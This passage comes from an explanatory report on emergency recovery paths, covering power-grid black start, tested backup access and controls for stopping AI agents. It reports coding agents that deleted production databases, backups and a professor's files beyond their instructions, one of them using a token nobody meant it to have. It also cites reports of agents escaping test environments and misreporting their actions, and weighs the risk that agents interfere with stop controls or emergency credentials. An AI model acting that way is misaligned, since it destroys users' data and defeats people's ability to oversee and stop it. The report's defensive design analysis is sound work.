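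The required test of a black-start generator is also incomplete, because it stops once the generator has powered a dead connection at its own site, without energising the transmission line or starting the next power station. This is like testing an emergency login without checking that it can change a router. Some operators voluntarily tested further and used what they learned to improve their plans. One company told FERC that generator staff were unfamiliar with the special operating mode that keeps a small, isolated grid stable.

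Money may be part of the problem. The Wall Street Journal reported that providers across the US can spend more on setting up and fuelling black-start generators than they are paid for them. FERC was told that fewer generators were applying for the role in Texas, though the operator still considered the number sufficient. This fits Rasmussen's theory, but it doesn't show that low pay caused the 2021 failures.

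The problem wasn't limited to Texas. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) reports that 155 black-start generators in the eastern US had outages, reduced output or failed starts during a storm in December 2022. This is a count, not a failure rate. NERC also identifies dependencies that an engineer might overlook. Some generators may need a waiver of pollution rules before they can run, so NERC recommends checking that the waiver process would work during a blackout. It also advises owners to plan how they would contact their fuel delivery companies.

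### Keeping a path in working order

Scheduled tests are the most direct way to deal with hidden faults, but equipment and people need different kinds of tests. One engineer can check an emergency line in an hour. A two-hour drill for 200 people costs $40,000 if each person's time is worth $100 an hour. A company might therefore test the equipment every month or quarter and hold a large drill once a year, with smaller exercises for new staff.

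Tests are most informative when they disable the normal path, for example by cutting off the identity provider before trying an emergency login. But as Google's database exercise showed, such a test can cause an outage. Engineers can limit the risk by testing the undo procedure first, starting with a small part of the system, and choosing a time when the right people are at work. A tabletop discussion is safer and may find gaps in the instructions. NERC accepts one as a substitute when winter tests aren't practical, but a discussion can't show that a cold generator will start on oil.

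An emergency method that is also used every day doesn't need a separate testing schedule. Joyner and colleagues recommend that companies make emergency software releases through their normal release system, with the speed limits raised. Google used to update the basic software on its data centre machines once a month and had built its tools around that timetable, so urgent security fixes required a growing list of exceptions. It then separated the decision about how fast to release software from the system that releases it. Engineers can now send out an emergency fix by changing some limits in a system they already know.

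Using an everyday method for recovery removes hidden faults but may bring back shared dependencies. OpenAI's engineers knew their ordinary tools well in 2024, but those tools needed the overloaded API server. In the earlier example, a separate path tested once a year was unavailable in 14% of outages. An everyday method with no hidden faults is better than that path only if fewer than 14% of outages disable it, or fewer than 7% if the company tests the separate path quarterly.

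A company can get most of both benefits by doing some routine work over the separate path, as tobrunet.ch suggests. If engineers use it once a week and fix any fault straight away, q falls to about 0.002 and u to 0.052, barely above the β of 0.05. However, somebody might connect the path to the company's single sign-on for convenience, which would raise β. Security staff may also object to frequent use of powerful credentials, so this approach is better suited to networks and consoles than to an emergency account whose key belongs in a safe.

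Automated checks can stop engineers from reintroducing known mistakes. Cloudflare now uses AI reviewers to check all its code against a mandatory set of engineering rules. If a reviewer flags a possible violation, the change needs an extra manual review. One rule bans a programming shortcut that makes software crash on unexpected input, as it did in the November 2025 outage. Another requires services to check that the systems they depend on are in the expected state. Cloudflare says these rules would have stopped both of its 2025 outages before release.

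That is plausible for those mistakes, because the company wrote the rules with them in mind. Its account gives no figures for how many violations the AI reviewers miss or how often they raise false alarms. Code review also can't detect an expired SIM card, a departed engineer or the combination to a safe stored in the wrong place. Uber's method of blocking access and watching what breaks checks more directly for dependencies between programs.

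Rasmussen argues that safety campaigns work only while they continue to push against the pressure to save money and effort, so he would be sceptical of relying on a single campaign. He also argues that people may use up any extra safety margin by taking more risks. A company with a good emergency path might, for example, become bolder about large changes. He prefers to show people where the limits of safe operation are and let them practise near them. For recovery paths, this could be a simple page that shows managers when somebody last used each line and login and whether it worked. If a test were cancelled, the old date would stay on the page.

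A legal requirement can protect tests from budget cuts, but only the tests it specifies. US grid companies must have a restoration plan, yet the required generator test stops early and the standard doesn't fully account for the grid's dependence on gas. After the 2021 freeze, FERC recommended testing dual-fuel generators entirely on their backup fuel. NERC made a similar recommendation for the rest of the country in November 2025, but both recommendations were voluntary.

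Rasmussen notes that detailed safety rules typically take regulators six to ten years to write, which is too slow for fast-changing technology. Regulators can instead require a result and let companies decide how to achieve it, though critics worry that such rules are too loose to enforce.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, combines the two approaches. It generally requires firms to test their recovery plans for computer systems at least once a year, and all but the smallest must include switching to backup systems. Firms have considerable freedom in how they test. A yearly test is a reasonable minimum for the spare line in the earlier example. But with only that yearly test, an emergency login that breaks once a year would be out of order 37% of the time.

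## Whether AI agent platforms have equivalents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a command line or a payment system. An agent platform is the software that runs agents, gives them tools and credentials, and records and can stop their actions. The platform's control plane can fail, as any control plane can.

Suppose the retailer now uses AI in three ways. A thousand agents answer customers and issue refunds, another agent diagnoses network faults, and the website's search box relies on a model that an outside company runs.

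| What goes wrong | What an independent path would be |
|---|---|
| The refund agents start paying the wrong people | A way to stop them, cancel their credentials and read their records without relying on the agents or the platform's usual login |
| The network fails and takes the repair agent with it | Engineers who can find and fix the fault themselves, with tools that need no model |
| The model provider has an outage | A second provider or a simpler search, already tested |

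Engineers have long experience with spare tools and second suppliers. Stopping the refund agents is less familiar, because the agents can keep acting while people try to stop them.

### Pressing stop on three platforms

Microsoft's Foundry Control Plane lists a company's agents in one place and lets an administrator stop them. Microsoft warns that stopping an agent might take a few minutes, and that it prevents new runs but "doesn't terminate existing runs". Microsoft also says that stopping an agent removes its infrastructure, but doesn't explain how a run could continue after that. If an agent runs outside Microsoft's supported platforms, Foundry can only block incoming requests, and the agent keeps running.

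Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether hosted agents, which run in containers on its cloud, can be started and stopped manually. Foundry's list of supported actions includes both, but *Manage hosted agents* rules them out, so operators would need to check which is right before an emergency. According to *Manage hosted agents*, the platform removes an agent's computing power after 15 idle minutes, and an administrator who wants to end active sessions sooner can delete the agent permanently.

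AWS has a more direct command for its AgentCore platform. According to AWS's *Stop a running session*, the command immediately ends a session, even one that has stopped responding, and requires the session's ID and a permission from AWS's login system. Each call ends one session, so the retailer would need an up-to-date list of a thousand IDs.

Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents lets customers interrupt a running session. Anthropic's *Session operations* cautions that an idle session isn't necessarily finished, because a workflow may still be open. To remove a running agent's tools, an administrator must first interrupt the agent, and the change applies only to that session (Anthropic). A scheduled agent will start a new session at the next set time unless someone uses the pause feature described in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*.

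| Platform | What the stop command does | What the command depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Prevents new runs | Azure and a Microsoft login |
| AWS AgentCore | Ends one session | AWS and an AWS permission |
| Claude Managed Agents | Interrupts one session | Anthropic's service and an API key |

All three controls run on the service that runs the agents. If Foundry loses contact with the platform where an agent runs, it shows the agent's status as "Unknown". Microsoft advises checking the platform and the logs and, if that doesn't help, stopping and restarting the agent. For an agent built in Logic Apps, Microsoft's workflow service, an administrator can instead stop the resource that hosts it, which also stops every other workflow there. That might still work if Foundry were down, but both depend on Azure.

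The frameworks developers use to build agents can have a similar weakness. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks, including OpenAI's Agents SDK and Microsoft's Agent Framework, and found that actions could still take effect after a pause, cancellation or timeout.

A company can have a partly independent way to stop an agent if it runs some of the system itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, customers can host the agent's sandbox, the isolated space where it runs commands, on their own machines. They could then switch those machines off without Anthropic's help.

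### Cancelling credentials and keeping records

Administrators can also stop an agent by cutting off its logins. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes how to disable one agent's identity or refuse new login tokens to all of a company's agent identities at once. The company-wide block is the closest thing in Microsoft's instructions to a master switch, and administrators can reverse it.

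Microsoft's block on agent identities has some gaps. Microsoft doesn't say what happens to tokens that agents already hold. If those tokens kept working for an hour, a thousand agents taking six actions a minute could take up to 360,000 more actions. The block would also miss any older agents that use ordinary software identities. And it may disable Microsoft's own security agents, which the company might be using to investigate.

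Microsoft recommends trying these policies in a mode that only reports what they would block. The retailer should do that in advance, so that nobody has to choose between testing a policy and stopping agents immediately. An Entra outage would prevent administrators from applying the block, but it would probably also prevent agents from getting new tokens, so many would stop as their existing tokens expired.

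Anthropic's customers can store agents' secrets in vaults, and can archive or delete those vaults through Anthropic's API (Anthropic's *Vaults*). A program that has already copied a secret might still be able to use it afterwards. Revoking the secret at the service that issued it is safer, and works even when Anthropic's service is down.

Foundry reads its records from Application Insights, another Azure service, which customers have to set up before a run because it doesn't capture earlier ones. Anthropic's service keeps the history of each session, which customers can fetch in full. An agent without access to these services can't alter its own record. But the retailer may be unable to read the records when the provider is down, so it should regularly copy them to storage that neither the agents nor the provider controls.

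The nearest equivalent to a baseboard management controller is a design that NVIDIA (2026) published in September, which places a separate processor on each server's only path to the model. As NVIDIA (2026) explained in October, the processor inspects the agent's messages and memory, keeps tamper-evident records, and can cut the agent off within milliseconds. The processor doesn't depend on software on the server, so an agent that took over the server could not simply switch it off.

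Without the model, an agent can't choose new actions, although a command that is already running might finish. The design has the same drawbacks as other management hardware. If the processor fails, healthy agents may lose their model too, and an attacker who controls the processor has power over everything behind it. NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, describes how the design should work but doesn't report how often it has stopped a misbehaving agent.

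### Why an agent may need to stop

Static stability works well for a web server because yesterday's settings are usually still right today. An agent keeps making new decisions, and its last instructions may be a poor guide to them. If supervisors lose contact with the agent, nobody can correct its mistakes before it builds on them. An unsupervised agent may therefore need to stop where a web server should keep running.

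A lease sets a limit on how long an agent may continue. Suppose each of the retailer's 1,000 agents takes six actions a minute and has a 10-minute lease. If contact fails just after they have all renewed, they can take up to

1,000 × 6 × 10 = 60,000 actions

before the last lease expires. A shorter lease reduces that number but stops useful work during brief outages. The table assumes that agents renew every 30 seconds and start working again as soon as contact returns.

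| Lease | Most actions after contact is lost | Average number of actions lost in a five-minute outage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6,000 | 25,500 |
| 5 minutes | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| 10 minutes | 60,000 | None |
| 1 hour | 360,000 | None |

The right lease depends on what the agents are doing. Let p be the chance that an unsupervised action is harmful, and suppose a harmful action costs c times as much as a useful one is worth. Continuing has a positive expected value only if 1 − p is greater than pc, so the agent should stop when

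p > 1/(1 + c)

If a wrong action does 100 times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should stop when the probability of being wrong is above about 1%. If the ratio is 10,000, the threshold is about 0.01%. The agent therefore needs a lower threshold for deleting an account than for drafting a reply to a customer.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) proposes such a rule for agents on supercomputers. A machine may always take reversible actions, but it needs an unexpired lease to take an irreversible one. The machine counts its lease from when it sent its last signal and subtracts a safety margin, so it always gives up the lease before the coordinator treats it as expired. Under this rule, the retailer's agents could keep drafting replies during an outage but could not issue refunds.

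An outage can make a reversible action irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes according to what the person or program taking them could restore or compensate for afterwards. An edit to a customer's record is reversible if staff can reach the old version. If an outage cuts off access to the stored versions, the agent should treat the edit as irreversible until access is restored.

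Something other than the agent holding the lease should enforce it. In *HearthNet* (2026), a design for smart homes, a central agent rejects any command that carries an expired lease. After a crash, an agent must fetch the house's current state and request new authorisation before it can act. The retailer's payment system could refuse refunds from agents whose leases had expired, even if the agents ignored the deadline.

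Supervisors also have to notice when an agent stops reporting. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes marking an agent unreachable after 2.5 times its normal reporting interval, which allows for one lost message. If the retailer's agents report once a minute, they could take up to 15,000 actions between their last reports and being marked unreachable.

Stopping an agent can also cause damage. An agent that halts halfway through migrating a database may leave some records in the old format and some in the new. Platforms can reduce this risk by checking leases between complete steps, or by saving enough information to undo an unfinished step. Partly for this reason, a lease of a few minutes will often be more practical than an immediate halt.

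### What agents have deleted

A lease does not protect against an agent that can do all its damage in one action. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane identifies the agent as Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

PocketOS's AI agent found a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. It used a token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed this (The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”*). Railway's interface let a single call delete a volume and its backups without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data (TechSpot's *AI coding agent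 running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*), so the token could be used to destroy both.

PocketOS eventually recovered its data, so a copy must have survived somewhere. The Verge cautions that some details come from the chatbot's own account. The length of the disruption is also uncertain. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists a 30-hour outage, but Crane used that figure for his timeline of the whole incident.

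In July, a developer's agent confused a production database with a test one. Backups saved only part of the data, according to the Russian trade-press report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026).

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was luckier. On 4 November, he asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them because Dropbox had kept earlier versions that Claude could not access (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*).

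Cross also describes a September case in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, although the developer had told it to change only a test copy. A Windows link that makes one folder appear inside another had led it to the real files. A stop command that took a few minutes would have come too late. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports this as an allegation. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes another reported case, in which an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season.

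Press reports have the same selection bias as outage reports, so they can't show how often agents delete data or how often backups work. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but a count alone can't give a failure rate, and Cyera sells data-security products. The PocketOS and Baude cases still support keeping a copy of the data under an account that the agent can't use, preferably in storage where nobody can delete it for a fixed period.

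The precaution applies to emergency credentials too. The PocketOS agent solved its problem with a token that nobody had meant it to use. If an agent can read the file where a company keeps its break-glass password, it effectively has that password.

### Agents that repair other systems

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent monitors a customer's cloud systems, helps find faults and suggests repairs. An agent like this can save time in most incidents, but it needs a model to work and may rely on the login service, network or cloud that it is supposed to help repair.

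Two outages described earlier illustrate the risk. In February 2026, a backlog at Microsoft overwhelmed a service that lets software log in to other systems, and a repair agent that relied on that service might have been locked out. A repair tool built on OpenAI's models could have been unavailable for hours during the December 2024 outage. The companies' reports don't describe any customer's repair agent, so both examples are inferences from how the outages worked.

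The independent path consists of monitoring pages, command-line tools and written instructions that work without a model, and engineers who know how to use them. That knowledge fades as agents take over routine work. Suppose ten engineers each handle five incidents a year. If an agent takes over 90% of them, each engineer handles one every two years, and may be as unprepared as Google's engineer was when the password manager failed. The company can prevent this by regularly giving engineers an incident to solve with the agent switched off.

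Agents can also help keep emergency paths working. In the earlier example, q was about 0.025 when the company tested a spare line quarterly. An agent that tested the line every night could cut this to almost zero if somebody fixed the faults it found. But it would need access to the line, so a malfunctioning agent might damage both the system and its recovery path. If that raised β from 0.05 to more than about 0.073, the company would be worse off than with quarterly tests. An agent that can check a login but can't change anything carries much less of this risk.

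### When the model provider goes down

A second model provider helps only if it stays up when the first fails. Suppose each of two providers is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for only 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of one provider's downtime comes from causes that also disable the other, such as a cloud they both use, both are down for about 4.6 hours a year.

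The retailer can also create a shared point of failure itself. If it sends all requests through one gateway, a fault there cuts off both providers. The second provider may also run short of capacity if many of the first one's customers switch to it at once. A customer can lose a supplier whose service is working normally, as Railway did when Google Cloud suspended it, so the two accounts should not depend on each other either.

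Moving an agent to another provider is harder than moving a search box. A company using Claude Managed Agents, for example, may have its session histories and secrets stored with Anthropic, and would need its own copies to keep its agents running elsewhere. A different model may also misread instructions that the first one followed correctly. Microsoft's instructions for managing, disabling and hosting agents don't cover moving them to another model provider.

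The fallback is likely to break often because developers keep changing the agents' instructions and tools. If changes break it four times a year on average, it is broken 37% of the time with quarterly tests and 15% with monthly tests. Sending a small share of ordinary requests to the second provider every day would reveal most faults quickly, but the company would have to pay for two sets of tests and check two models for safety.

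Some services don't need a second model as a backup. The retailer's website could return to ordinary keyword search, and its customer service could take messages for staff to answer later. These fallbacks would give customers worse service, but they would work even if every model provider were down.

### Research on undoing agents' actions

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose building controls outside the agents, including a separate channel for agent traffic at services such as banks and shops. If malicious instructions began spreading from agent to agent, the service could close that channel while people kept using the ordinary one. With such a channel, the retailer's payment provider could stop the refund agents even if the agent platform had failed. Closing it would not stop any agent that used the website as a person does.

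Chan and colleagues also recommend oversight layers, which flag risky actions and let someone reject them, and rollbacks, which cancel or undo actions. A company can benefit from both even if few others adopt them. But people may ignore frequent warnings, and some harm, such as an injury caused by a robot, can't be undone. Easy rollbacks could also make developers and users less careful, because somebody else would pay for repairs. Chan and colleagues suggest making users pay part of the cost, as insurance customers do.

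Later research has done little to show that rollbacks work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and other information between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works included any rollback mechanism. None reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies rollback as the part of its design that existing systems are furthest from supporting.

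That design requires an opposite action for everything the agent has done outside its own system, such as a cancellation to reverse a booking. Actions with no opposite need explicit permission in advance. *Task-State Governance* (2026) adds that the undo screen should mark what it can't restore, so that users don't mistake a partial recovery for a complete one.

Stopping an agent is harder when it has given work to other agents. Suppose the retailer sends a separate stop command to each of its 1,000 agents, and each command works 99.9% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance that every agent stops is only 37%. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal and technical arrangement in which cancelling one agent's authority also invalidates the credentials of every agent below it. This replaces many commands with one, but notice of the cancellation still has to reach each service.

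### Whether a failure across many agents can be reversed

Independent paths would probably help with a failure involving many agents. If all the agents need the same model or payment system, closing one connection can stop them all at once, which is rarely possible with a thousand human employees. Most of the agents' work is digital, so a company can record each step and keep earlier versions of its data. Stopping agents quickly also leaves less to repair. In the earlier example, cutting off the retailer's agents after one minute leaves staff with at most 6,000 actions to review, compared with 60,000 after ten minutes.

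But even a small share of irreversible actions matters at this scale. If 99.99% of the 60,000 actions can be reversed, about six can't. Staff could probably compensate six customers who received a wrong message, but one of the six might instead be a payment to a thief.

Actions also become harder to undo when other agents build on them. Suppose one agent wrongly cancels 500 orders and another sells the returned stock to new customers. Restoring the cancelled orders would promise the same goods twice. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* notes that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with what other agents have done. The retailer could instead restore all its data to an earlier time, but if the fault went unnoticed for 30 minutes, the restore could discard up to 180,000 actions, most of them correct. It also would not bring back goods already sent or messages customers had read.

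If 1,000 agents run on the same model, one misleading instruction could cause many of them to make the same mistake. A monitoring agent that uses that model might miss the mistake for the same reason, so at least one check should rely on something simpler, such as a fixed spending limit.

The most serious objection is that an agent might interfere with the recovery path itself. The probability model used earlier assumes that β depends on shared wiring, power and software, and doesn't account for a system that looks for a way around its controls. NVIDIA cites recent reports from leading AI companies that agents broke out of test environments and that some misreported what they had done. If agents can find and use emergency credentials, past outages may be a poor guide to how often the recovery path will survive.

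This objection is a reason to put the stop control, the records and the backups where agents have no access. Those measures are still useful, since many of the reported deletions look like ordinary mistakes made with excessive permissions. Independent paths make it much more likely that people can stop a widespread failure and find out what happened, but are much less likely to let them undo it fully, because some effects will be in other companies' systems or in the physical world.

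Companies therefore also need to limit how much agents can do before anyone notices a problem. If the refund agents paid out $40 per action, 60,000 actions would cost $2.4 million. The payment system could cap refunds at $50,000 an hour and give the agents no permission to change the cap. The loss over those ten minutes would then be at most $50,000, or $100,000 if the cap reset partway through, even if every stop command failed.
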